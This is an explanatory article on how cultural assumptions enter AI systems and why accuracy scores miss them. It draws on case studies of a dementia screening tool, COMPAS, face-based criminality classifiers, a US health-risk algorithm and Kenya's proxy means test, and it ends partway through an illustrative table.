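# Cultural assumptions in AI systems: where they enter, why accuracy misses them, and how developers can find and handle them

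## What cultural assumptions are and what accuracy measures

A cultural assumption in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a belief about what is normal, valuable or meaningful that some communities hold and that developers build into the system as if all communities held it. Developers rarely do this on purpose. Most current AI systems learn from examples of human behaviour, such as messages, photographs and ratings, and how people behave depends partly on where and among whom they live. *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* (Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson, 2022) argues that any system that imitates human behaviour will therefore carry some culture's understanding of it, and that this can cause problems when the system is used among people who have a different understanding.

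Developers who work where directness is normal might build a tool that labels workplace messages rude or polite. The tool would label "Send me the figures by noon" polite, since to them it is an ordinary request. If a firm then installed the tool in an office where people soften a request, give a reason for it and begin with a greeting, the same sentence would read as a reprimand, but the tool would still label it polite.

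The tool has made no factual error. If it reported that a Polish message was in Portuguese, anyone with a dictionary could correct it, and the correction would hold everywhere. But whether "Send me the figures by noon" is rude depends on who is reading. A system can also get its facts right and still give a bad answer. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) includes an illustrative story about a Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models. The system names the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu because he played a significant role in Romanian history. He did play such a role, which is a reason to include him in a textbook but a poor reason to present him to a child as a role model.

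A statistical difference between groups is also distinct from a cultural assumption. Suppose a count of emails shows that writers in one country put "please" in 30 percent of their requests and writers in another put it in 60 percent. These figures don't establish how anyone ought to write. A developer makes a cultural assumption by treating the first country's habit as the standard and scoring the second country's messages against it. This doesn't require prejudice, in the sense of a hostile or demeaning attitude towards a group. The people who built the politeness tool may think well of the second office, or may never have thought about it. Prejudice does get into AI systems, often through the same data and labels, but removing it would not make the tool account for a second culture's norms of politeness.

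A cultural assumption causes harm only when it does not match the culture of the people a system serves. A politeness tool needs some standard of politeness, and its developers' own standard would harm nobody if the tool served only their office. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish five forms of mismatch. A system may work less well for some cultures, impose its developers' categories on people who classify things differently, or miss local dangers, such as terms of abuse that outsiders do not recognise. It may also offend against local norms or reduce a people's history and identity to a caricature.

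### Culture, country and language

All this depends on the word "culture", which has no agreed definition. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in large language models (systems that learn from masses of text to produce language) and found that none explicitly defined it. The meanings it lists include heritage, such as art and food; conventions for dealing with other people, such as politeness; and the whole way of life that distinguishes one group from another. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022), a framework for researchers in natural language processing, instead names four ways in which cultures vary: the form and style of what people say, the knowledge they assume they share, the topics they find worth discussing, and their values. The politeness tool goes wrong on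 form and style, and possibly on values.

Instead of defining culture, researchers usually pick a measurable proxy for it. Of the 90 papers that Adilazuarda and colleagues classified, 37 used region and 35 used language, with 17 using both. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) examined 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36 percent used nationality. Many of the papers acknowledged in their limitations sections that the choice was too coarse.

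Country and language are too coarse to stand in for culture, because borders reflect wars and treaties as well as shared habits, and very different societies can share a language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a sick person in Buenos Aires or a health worker in a village in Oaxaca, in southern Mexico. These people differ in their beliefs about health, their clinical norms and the resources available to them. Culture can also shift within one person. Zhou and colleagues draw on sociolinguistics, the study of language in social life, to describe culture as something people make and remake in dealing with each other, so that one person can occupy several cultural roles. For example, an engineer may be blunt when reviewing a colleague's code and very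 indirect with a grandmother an hour later.

A correct statement about a group may still be of little use to a developer. Anthropologists call a description "thin" if it only records, from an outsider's view, that people of a certain type do a certain thing, and "thick" if it includes those people's own explanation. "Staff in this office dislike direct requests" is a thin description. It leaves open whether two junior staff can be direct with each other, and whether people are offended by the directness or by a missing greeting.

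The proxies remain in use because they are convenient. Every text is in some language, but few texts come with information about the writer's beliefs and circumstances. Developers can still show that a system contains a cultural assumption by finding one community in which the assumed belief is false, without having to draw the boundaries of every culture.

### The stages of building a system

Assumptions can enter at any point between the first idea for a system and its daily use. The stages below are in their usual order, though teams often go back and repeat one.

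1. In choosing the target, the quantity or category that the system will predict, the developers settle on "rudeness", as though a message had a fixed amount of it whoever wrote it and whoever read it.
2. In collecting data, they gather messages from offices in their own country, where curt requests are ordinary prose.
3. In labelling, annotators (people whom the developers pay or ask to supply labels, and who often disagree) mark each message rude or polite by the manners they grew up with.
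4. In training, the developers adjust the system until its outputs reproduce those labels as closely as possible, so that the annotators' manners become the system's rule.
5. In product design, they attach a red warning and a suggested rewrite to every message the tool calls rude, on the view that a writer would always want to be less so.
6. In use, a manager in another country turns the tool on staff whose manners none of the earlier stages took into account.

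Later stages do not reliably fix problems from earlier ones. If all the messages come from offices where people write bluntly, careful labelling will not add the missing greetings.

### Accuracy, ground truth and two kinds of error

Before release, developers test the system on examples that they kept out of training, called the test set. Each example has a label, which is its recorded answer. A common score is accuracy, the share of the system's outputs that match the labels. The labels that developers treat as correct, in training or testing, are called the ground truth, even when they record opinions. For a politeness tool, the ground truth is some annotators' judgments of how polite certain messages were. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or examples that researchers use to compare systems.

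Suppose the developers test the politeness tool on 1,000 messages, of which the annotators labelled 200 rude and 800 polite. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Annotators' label: rude | Annotators' label: polite |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's output: rude | 140 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) |
| Tool's output: polite | 60 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) |

The tool agrees with the annotators on 140 + 760 = 900 of the 1,000 messages, so its accuracy is 90 percent. That is only 10 points more than a tool would score by calling every message polite. The other two cells count the errors. A false positive is a polite message that the tool flags as rude. The false positive rate is the share of polite messages it flags, which is 40 of 800, or 5 percent. A false negative is a rude message that the tool fails to flag. The false negative rate is the share of rude messages it misses,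 which is 60 of 200, or 30 percent.

Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, but Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that cultures can differ in the weight they give to each. Where an unintended insult can end a working relationship, missing a rude message is far worse than giving a needless warning, but the warning may be worse where staff resent correction by software.

Now let the staff of the second office label the same 1,000 messages, and leave the tool's outputs as they are. The staff agree with the first annotators except about 150 curt requests, which the annotators and the tool both called polite and which the staff call rude. The matches fall from 900 to 750, and accuracy from 90 percent to 75. There are now 350 rude messages, of which the tool misses 210, so the false negative rate doubles to 60 percent. The tool is the same tool. Its accuracy was always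 a measure of agreement with one set of labels, and the original test could not have exposed the problem, because none of its labels came from the second office. (Whether any such labels capture politeness is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept that people use it to measure.)

A benchmark can cover many countries and still miss cultural assumptions. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that a benchmark may look cross-cultural while testing only one narrow part of culture, such as answers to national questionnaires about values, or trivia. The test material can also carry assumptions. Mihalcea and colleagues mention reading comprehension tests that may assume familiarity with Western literature.

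### WEIRD samples and the map of values

Psychologists faced a version of this problem before most AI developers did. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) introduced the acronym WEIRD for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. It cited an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 68 percent of research subjects came from the United States and 96 percent from Western industrialised countries, which held about 12 percent of the world's population. Researchers still presented their findings as applying to people in general. When Henrich and colleagues compared results across populations, WEIRD subjects were often outliers, in fields from moral reasoning to visual perception. Even the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, varied in strength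 between societies.

According to the review, human beings probably still share many psychological features. The word "outlier" also calls for caution, because psychologists designed many of the experiments for Western students and then took them abroad. Experiments first designed elsewhere might have made some other population look unusual.

Psychology samples still come mostly from Western countries. In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) counted 1,293 samples in five British psychology journals from 2021 to 2023. Western countries supplied 67.6 percent of them and Africa 1.2 percent, and the articles named no country for 13.1 percent. The earlier 96 percent figure came from different journals, so comparing the two numbers gives only a rough idea of the change. AI researchers have since borrowed the acronym. Mihalcea and colleagues use it in their title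 but add in a footnote that its dimensions do not perfectly fit AI.

Judging how far a system's assumptions are from a population's beliefs requires a record of those beliefs. Many researchers use the World Values Survey, an academic project that has asked people about their values in waves since the early 1980s and began its eighth wave in January 2024. Combined with data from its sister project, the European Values Study, it includes 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories between 1981 and 2022, according to the European study's *new dataset versions* page.

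The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the survey questions to draw the Inglehart-Welzel map, a chart that shows each country as a single point. One of the ten asks whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be good, bad or something the respondent would not mind. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom, where religion, family and authority matter a great deal, to secular-rational values at the top, where they matter less and people more readily accept divorce or euthanasia. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values on the right, which favour individual autonomy and tolerance of diversity.

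AI researchers compare models with the map and the surveys behind it, treating the survey averages as the ground truth. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) plotted 107 countries and territories using answers to ten survey questions, asked language models the same questions, and measured the distance from each model's point to each country's. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements with survey data and found the closest match for WEIRD countries. The model's judgements varied with the language of the question, but the variation did not reproduce the moral differences between countries, which is another reason not to treat a language as equivalent to a culture.

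Inglehart and Welzel report that the map's two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on the ten questions, but showing each country as a single point hides disagreement within it. The ten questions are about values and do not cover manners, humour or food, so two countries could be close together on the map and differ completely over how to ask a colleague for figures by noon. Tao and colleagues add that a model's answers to a survey may not predict what it does in ordinary use.

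The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) announcement itself contains a cultural assumption. It calls the movement of populations towards the upper right of the map, as they grow richer and better educated, an "emancipatory moral progression". Someone who ranks duty to parents above personal autonomy could call the same movement a decline.

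## Why high accuracy does not show that a system is ethical

A high accuracy score shows that a system usually reproduces the labels in its test set. Anyone who concludes from the score that the system is ethical is assuming five more things:

1. The labels capture the concept that the developers mean.
2. The people in the test sample resemble the people the system will meet.
3. The errors fall fairly across those people.
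4. The cost of each kind of error is acceptable.
5. Somebody should be doing the task at all, and the organisation that has the system is the right one to do it.

The accuracy calculation uses only outputs and labels, so it cannot establish any of the five. A cultural assumption can make each of them false, but so can other things. Some of the clearest cases below come from medicine and criminal justice and have little to do with culture.

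### Whether the labels capture the concept

Nobody can observe politeness, or a person's risk of committing a crime, the way they can observe height. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such things unobservable theoretical constructs. Researchers have to infer them from things they can observe, and the inference depends on assumptions. Many American school districts, for example, use statistical models based on changes in pupils' test scores to measure how effective teachers are. Such a model might predict next year's scores very well without showing that rising scores are what people mean by good teaching. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience received 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and it is hard to believe that the teaching had changed that much.

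Computer scientists mostly test whether a model predicts well on data it has not seen. Social scientists also examine construct validity, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into seven aspects. The right-hand column applies them to the invented politeness tool.

| Aspect | What it asks | For the politeness tool |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Would a reader laugh at the messages it calls rude? |
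| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Does it take account of who is writing to whom? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures that researchers have already validated? | Do its ratings match those from a careful interview study? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other concept by mistake? | Does it really detect short messages, or second-language English? |
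| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that played no part in building it? | Do the messages it flags lead to complaints? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support interesting hypotheses about the concept? | Does it find people politer to their superiors? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Do staff start writing to please the software? |

Accuracy on a test set is not among the seven kinds of validity. Predictive validity is different from accuracy because it concerns facts other than the labels. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so there is no pass mark. When people disagree about what a concept means, Jacobs and Wallach ask developers at least to state which meaning they have adopted. For the politeness tool, the statement would be "a message is polite if people in our office think so", and readers could then see the cultural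 assumption.

Labels can be free of mistakes and still record the wrong thing. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, defines "target specification bias" as a mismatch between what the labels record and what decision-makers want to know. In the main example, from 1995, Rich Caruana and a team were working on models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network scored 0.86 on a common measure called AUC, which means that, given one patient who died and one who survived, it would rate the first as riskier 86 percent of the time. But a more readable model that used the same data contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

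Fewer pneumonia patients with asthma died because doctors gave them more care, often sending them straight to intensive care. The records were right about who had died, but the doctors needed to know who would die if every patient received the same care, and no record could contain that. More data from the same hospital would not have exposed the problem, because doctors there would have kept giving asthmatic patients extra care.

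Culture can create the same gap. Tal mentions that some patients refuse certain treatments, and that refusal may correlate with religion. If a model is trained on records of recovery, its predictions of who is likely to get well would then partly reflect who accepts treatment.

Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, put validity first among three requirements for using a predictive system in high-stakes decisions. A valid system predicts what its developers say it predicts. Value-alignment means that its goals and behaviour comply with the values of the people it affects, and reliability means that its results stay consistent across users, occasions and conditions. They call validity a prerequisite for values such as fairness. Courts, for instance, want to know who will commit another crime,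 but developers often train on records of who was arrested again, and American police arrest some racial groups more often than others even for crimes that the groups commit at similar rates. Making the predictions of arrest equally accurate for every group would not make them fair predictions of crime. (Health costs as a proxy for illness, and income as a proxy for social standing, raise the same worry.)

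### Whether the test sample resembles the people the system will meet

A group missing from the developers' data is usually missing from the test set too. Coston and colleagues call this population misalignment. For example, a lender can see whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. If it trains and tests a model on those borrowers, the accuracy score leaves out everyone it turned away, although the model will have to judge people like them. In earlier work on consumer lending, Coston and others found that differences between groups in a model's predictions looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. Research on police stops in New York found that error rates could be equal across groups among the people officers had stopped and still differ significantly between groups among all the city's residents.

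A lender is more likely to notice that its records don't represent its customers when it takes its model to a new country, because everyone involved knows that the customers there are different. Missing groups are harder to notice when the lender uses the model at home.

### How the errors are shared out

Suppose the test sample is good, with 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the developers can choose between two models.

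| | Group A (900 people) | Group B (100 people) | Everyone (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 96%: 36 errors | 70%: 30 errors | 93.4%: 66 errors |
| Second model | 92%: 72 errors | 92%: 8 errors | 92.0%: 80 errors |

The first model is more accurate, but it is wrong for 30 percent of group B. The second makes 14 more errors in total, but members of group B are no more likely than anyone else to be affected by one. People who want as few errors as possible will prefer the first model, while people who think a system should not fail nearly a third of a minority will prefer the second.

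The disagreement is about how much weight an error in each group should have. Moving from the first model to the second adds 36 errors in group A and removes 22 in group B, so the second model is better if an error in group B counts for more than about 1.6 times an error in group A (36 divided by 22). Accuracy counts the errors equally, and nothing in the test data supports that choice over any other weighting. The ranking also depends on the makeup of the sample. If group B made up more than about 15 percent of the sample instead of 10 percent, the second model would have the higher accuracy, though neither model had changed.

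If the developers could tell which group each person belonged to, and the law let them use that information, they could run the first model for group A and the second for group B, and reach 95.6 percent overall. This is difficult when the groups are cultures, because a person's culture is seldom recorded.

*False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap in CognoMemory, a British system that screens people for dementia and milder cognitive impairment. A virtual agent takes each person through 14 questions and tasks, such as recalling recent news, describing a picture and reading aloud. Classifiers (models that sort cases into categories) then label the speaker from the recording as healthy, mildly impaired or living with dementia. The researchers collected 263 hours of speech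 from 1,395 people. Most spoke only English, but 202 also spoke Somali, Chinese or a language common in British South Asian communities. The researchers recruited these multilingual speakers through four community centres in Sheffield and Bradford.

All 202 multilingual speakers and all 219 monolingual speakers in the comparison groups were healthy, so every finding of impairment was a false positive. With the best classifiers, the false positive rate was 12 percent in one monolingual group and 16 percent in the other, and between 28 and 37 percent in the four multilingual groups. The pooled rates were 13.2 percent for monolingual speakers and 33.2 percent for multilingual speakers. A single accuracy figure for all 421 people would have been 77 percent, which would not have shown the difference between the groups.

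The more accurate classifiers were also more biased. One that used only the sound of the voice averaged 67 percent accuracy, with no significant difference between monolingual and multilingual speakers. A classifier that used the speaker's words averaged 71 percent, and language models trained further on the transcripts averaged 73 percent. Both did significantly worse for multilingual speakers, particularly on memory, fluency and reading tasks. The language models averaged about 67 percent across the four multilingual groups, the same as the sound-only classifier's average for all speakers. Using the words seems to have made the system much better for monolingual speakers but to have done little for the others.

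The transcription software was not significantly worse for multilingual speakers, so it does not explain the gap. What people talked about may partly explain it. In answers about the news and their schooldays, speakers with dementia mentioned places. Healthy speakers also mentioned public figures, such as British prime ministers, and South Asian speakers were likely to mention where they or their families came from, such as Pakistan or Lahore. If a classifier learned to treat mentions of prime ministers as a sign of health, it would contain a cultural assumption about what a healthy person remembers.

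The study could not measure how many cases the system misses among multilingual speakers, because those with an impairment did not have enough English to complete the assessment. Some recordings from the community centres contained background noise or other people's speech, which may account for part of the gap. Leaving out the words and using only sound does not reliably remove the gap. When the researchers trained their classifiers on DementiaBank, a public dataset, even the sound-only one did significantly worse for multilingual speakers.

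### What each kind of error costs

Even accuracy reported separately for each group does not distinguish between kinds of error, which may harm different people. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. If a judge relies on it, a false positive may keep someone in jail who would have committed no crime, and a false negative may release someone who goes on to harm a stranger. Jacobs and Wallach describe an investigation that found COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly scored white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims could be true, but researchers later proved that an imperfect system cannot meet both sides' standards when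 the groups' rates of reoffending differ. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about values, and that the mathematics obscured this from the people whom the scores affected.

The harm from errors also depends on how rare the condition is. Wu and Zhang trained classifiers to tell identity photographs of convicted Chinese men from those of other men, and worked through an example in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016). One classifier flagged 89 percent of the convicted men and 7 percent of the others, and they put the crime rate in China at 0.36 percent. Among 100,000 men, 360 would then be criminals, and the classifier would flag about 320 of them, along with about 6,975 of the other 99,640. A flagged man would have a 4.39 percent chance of being a criminal.

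On those figures, the classifier would be 93 percent accurate, but about 96 of every 100 men it flagged would be innocent. A rule that flagged nobody would be 99.64 percent accurate. Wu and Zhang offered their calculation to calm public fears about the research. They also said they strongly opposed any practical use of the research, and their calculation gives police a good reason not to use the classifier.

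### Whether anyone should do the task

Wu and Zhang used 1,856 photographs, nearly half of them of convicted men, and reported 89.5 percent accuracy. In 2020 Hashemi and Hall reported 97 percent accuracy in a journal article, and Harrisburg University issued a press release promising software that could identify criminals from a picture of the face with 80 percent accuracy and "no racial bias". The university withdrew the press release, and Hashemi and Hall agreed with the journal to retract the article. In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020), Bowyer, King and colleagues argue that no such system can work.

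Their first objection concerns the labels. A developer might have five photographs of one man, taken before he ever thought of committing a crime, after he decided to commit one, after he committed it, in prison, and after his release. A developer who labels all five "criminal" must believe that some people are born criminals and that it shows in their faces. A developer who starts the label at a later photograph must believe that making a plan, carrying it out or being in prison changes the face. The label also depends on the law. When Bowyer and colleagues wrote, marijuana was illegal under American federal law, but about fifteen states had decriminalised its recreational use. The same person, with the same face, could be a criminal or not depending on which law the developer chose.

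Bowyer and colleagues also explain the high scores. Hashemi and Hall's "criminal" faces all came from one collection of police photographs, digitised from prints with a single model of camera, and their "non-criminal" faces all came from five other collections. A classifier could therefore reach 97 percent accuracy by telling digitised prints from photographs taken live, or one file format from another. Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the same police collection from a set of ordinary photographs, and it was 95.86 percent accurate. It then labelled 63 percent of the faces in a third collection criminal, although the researchers expected almost nobody in that collection to have a conviction.

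Wu and Zhang matched their photographs more carefully, and they reported that their classifiers failed when the labels were random, as they should. But the two sets of photographs still came from different sources. Wu and Zhang conceded that treating a court conviction as the ground truth was "a serious oversight", and that their results would probably have been weaker if they could have controlled for social class. Some Western critics thought the classifier had merely learned to detect smiles, since the non-criminal faces seemed to have a hint of one. Wu and Zhang's Chinese students and colleagues looked for the smiles and saw only somewhat more relaxed faces. This difference in perception is a small piece of evidence against Bowyer and colleagues' view that reading emotions from faces is a sound use of facial analysis.

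Poor labels and poor samples are enough to condemn systems that fail, but the research on sexual orientation is harder to dismiss. In 2017 Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang of Stanford University reported that software could infer whether people were gay or straight from dating-site photographs, with 91 percent accuracy for men. According to *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality*, that figure applies only when the software compares two men, one of whom is known to be gay, and accuracy outside the laboratory would be much lower. Even so, *A Replication Study* (2019) reports in its full title that machine learning models can make the prediction.

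Critics mostly dispute what the software detects. Wang and Kosinski had pointed to the shape of the face, but Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, point to make-up and other choices about appearance. In their reanalysis, a handful of yes-or-no questions about how people present themselves did almost as well as the software, according to Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation*. Choices about appearance vary with time and place. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object that this kind of research takes something social out of its context. Sandelson (2018) adds that Wang and Kosinski never defined sexual orientation and assumed that it is fixed.

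Suppose a developer answered all these critics and built a system that could identify gay people with high accuracy. A government that persecutes gay people would find it more useful than the flawed one, a danger Wang and Kosinski themselves warned of. The same system would do much less harm on a dating site whose members had already stated whom they wanted to meet, so whether to build it depends on who will use it as well as on what it does.

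Jacobs and Wallach would settle such cases under consequential validity, by which nobody should use a measurement where doing so would compromise values that people wish to uphold. Coston and colleagues want developers to ask whether a model is appropriate at all, and warn that a checklist of steps to complete before release presupposes that the model will be released. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) quotes earlier research that takes a more sweeping view. It holds that systems that predict individuals' futures to make decisions about them are "presumptively illegitimate", so anyone who wanted to build one would have to justify it.

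### The case for accuracy

A serious reply to this argument is that an inaccurate system is itself unethical, because it harms the people it gets wrong and takes money and trust that could have gone to something that works. Raji and colleagues use the term "fallacy of AI functionality" for the assumption that an AI system has some basic competence and only needs to become fairer or safer. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* builds on their argument in preferring to refuse some systems rather than reform them. The criminality classifiers, for example, may be detecting file formats instead of criminals, which is enough reason to reject them without a theory of justice.

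The reply is strongest in medical diagnosis. Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on the patient's culture, and patients usually want to know. A developer whose system is highly accurate within every group of patients has done most of what anyone could ask. Tal argues that an apparent conflict between accuracy and fairness can come from measuring accuracy against the wrong target. If developers corrected the pneumonia model to predict how asthmatic patients would fare without extra care, it would be more accurate and fairer.

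When a system makes errors, it matters how they are divided among groups and how serious each kind is. High accuracy in every group reduces both problems but does not remove them. Two groups can each have 90 percent accuracy even if the errors in one are false alarms and the errors in the other are missed cases. Developers can also report results only for groups they have thought to separate and managed to recruit, which in the British study left out multilingual people with dementia. Testing the system in the clinic that will use it resolves most of the concern about whether the sample matches the patients, as long as the clinic's patients stay much the same.

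Tal uses "accuracy" in a different sense from the ordinary accuracy score, so Tal's argument does not defend that score. The improved pneumonia model would accurately predict what would happen under equal care. No hospital has recorded those outcomes, and none could ethically find them out by withholding treatment. Developers would have to estimate them, after first deciding what "equal" should include. Tal expects that patients, doctors, insurers and officials may disagree about that.

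An accuracy requirement rules out systems that do not work, but it gives no reason to reject a working system whose task should not be done at all. This seldom matters in diagnosis, because a patient who comes to a clinic has asked for the answer. But if an employer ran a dementia classifier over recordings of staff phone calls, greater accuracy would let the employer learn more about people who had never agreed to a test.

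## Choosing what to predict and what to use as evidence

A government may want to know who is poor, or a hospital may want to know who is ill, but developers can only train a system to predict something that somebody has recorded. They therefore choose a target to stand in for poverty or illness, such as a household's monthly spending or a patient's medical bills. Then they choose the evidence the system will use to predict that target, such as the material of a roof or last year's prescriptions. Both the target and the evidence are proxies, and each depends on a belief about how people live, for example that ill people see doctors, or that a family with a radio has money to spare.

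### Health spending in place of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme.

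The developers had left race out of the data, and their target was each patient's medical costs over the year. Judged by that target, the scores were fair. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower because they received less care. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own perceptions of Black patients.

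The developers had assumed that the amount a health system spends on people shows how ill they are. That assumption works for patients who can get to a clinic and trust what they hear there. For other patients, predicting costs more accurately would only have reproduced the shortfall in their care more closely. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

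They then trained three new models that differed only in their target. When the target was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group. The share was 21 percent for avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7 percent for the number of active chronic conditions. The total-cost model was better at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs, compared with 12.1 percent for the chronic-conditions model, so a hospital that tested both on costs would have chosen the wrong model.

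The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The new target is still a proxy, because an illness enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so it may understate illness among people who seldom see a doctor.

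Developers often choose a target because the data are available. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten articles about tools that use doctors' notes to support clinical decisions. Where the target did not match the clinical goal, developers had chosen it because of the datasets available, and they justified continuing by citing other goals.

### Kenya's means test

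The Kenyan government had no income records for most of the people it wanted to insure, because about 83 percent of the country's workers are in the informal economy and have no payslips. In October 2024 a new Social Health Authority replaced the old national insurance fund, which informal workers could choose to join for a flat 500 shillings a month. Registration became compulsory, and the contribution became 2.75 percent of household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about US$2.30) a month. Employers deduct it from salaries. For people without a salary, the authority estimates income with a proxy means test, a method that the World Bank economist Margaret Grosh helped formalise in the 1990s. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024) describes a second use of the method under the new law, identifying the poorest households so that the government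 can pay their premiums.

To build such a test, researchers start with a detailed survey of how some households live and what they consume. They use linear regression to find the weights for household characteristics that best predict consumption. Officials can then ask any other household about the same characteristics and add up the weights.

In May 2026 Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and *The Guardian* published an investigation of the Kenyan test. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) follows Grace, a volunteer health worker in Nairobi, who helps people answer questions about what kind of toilet they use, what their roof is made of and whether they own a radio. The authority released its list of 43 variables only after the reporters complained to the Ombudsman. It had trained the model to predict the logarithm of consumption per person,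 using the 2021 Kenya Continuous Household Survey of about 17,000 households. According to the investigation, the survey data date from 2020. Economists often prefer consumption to income because people report what they spend more reliably than what they earn.

Africa Uncensored gives the example of an invented couple, Kamau and Wanjiku, who have two children and grow maize on a small plot in Murang'a County. Their harvest has been bad, but they still have the radio they bought in a better year. Owning their house adds 3,287 shillings to their predicted income, a phone adds 2,970, electricity 2,139 and the radio 1,234, while an iron roof subtracts 1,710. The prediction comes to 18,500 shillings, but they earn 11,000, so at 2.75 percent they would pay about 509 shillings instead of 303.

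A consultancy hired by the authority, IDinsight, had warned it about such errors. Just before the launch, IDinsight reported that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey contained too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and Kenya had been through several economic shocks since it was conducted. No newer data existed, so IDinsight proposed adjustments and a way for people to contest their charges. It estimated that the adjustments would improve predictions for low-income households by 7 percent, but did not guarantee an overall improvement. The government launched the system days later. It is unclear whether it ever adopted the adjustments, as the authority told the reporters in November 2025 that it was using the original model.

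The reporters rebuilt that model from the survey and the list of variables, training it on 80 percent of the households and testing it on the rest. In its published methodology, Lighthouse Reports gives these results:

- Among the poorest households, the model predicted consumption correctly for 16 percent and overestimated it for 80 percent.
- Among the wealthiest, it underestimated consumption for more than 60 percent.
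- Of the households in the poorest 40 percent, it placed 39 percent above that group. Of those in the poorest quarter, it placed more than half too high.

The model was most likely to miss poor households that did not fit the usual picture of poverty, such as those with electricity, a secondary education or a home in a richer county. One young woman in the survey, from Meru County, walks four kilometres to work as a farmhand and eats less than she would like. The model predicted nearly twice her actual income, partly because her home had wooden walls and electricity and she had finished high school.

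When the reporters added IDinsight's adjustments, the share of correct placements fell from 54 to 47 percent. IDinsight had tested its changes on its own survey, which may explain why the results differ. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), academics at three universities reviewed the replication. The replication is still a reconstruction, and the authority may have added steps it did not disclose. The test also used survey answers, whereas people who register answer for themselves and may leave things out.

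### Why the model overestimates low incomes

Researchers often score this kind of model by R², the share of the variation in income between households that its predictions account for. They don't use the share of correct answers because predicted incomes almost never match true incomes exactly. In the replication, R² was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones, which is typical of proxy means tests.

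Many households give the same answers about roofs, toilets and radios, and the model has to give them all the same prediction. The best single guess for such a group is its average, which is too high for its poorest members and too low for its richest. Across the whole population, the expected prediction for a household with true income *y* is roughly

mean + R² × (*y* − mean).

This follows because least-squares regression, which chooses weights to minimize the squared errors, produces errors that are uncorrelated with its predictions. The covariance of predictions and true incomes therefore equals the variance of the predictions, which is R² times the variance of true incomes. A straight line fitted to the predictions, with true income on the horizontal axis, then has a slope of R². The slope ranges from 1, when the predictions are perfect, to 0, when the model predicts the mean income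 for every household.

Suppose that the mean income is 20,000 shillings a month and R² is 0.5. These figures are invented.

| True income | Expected prediction | 2.75% of true income | 2.75% of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
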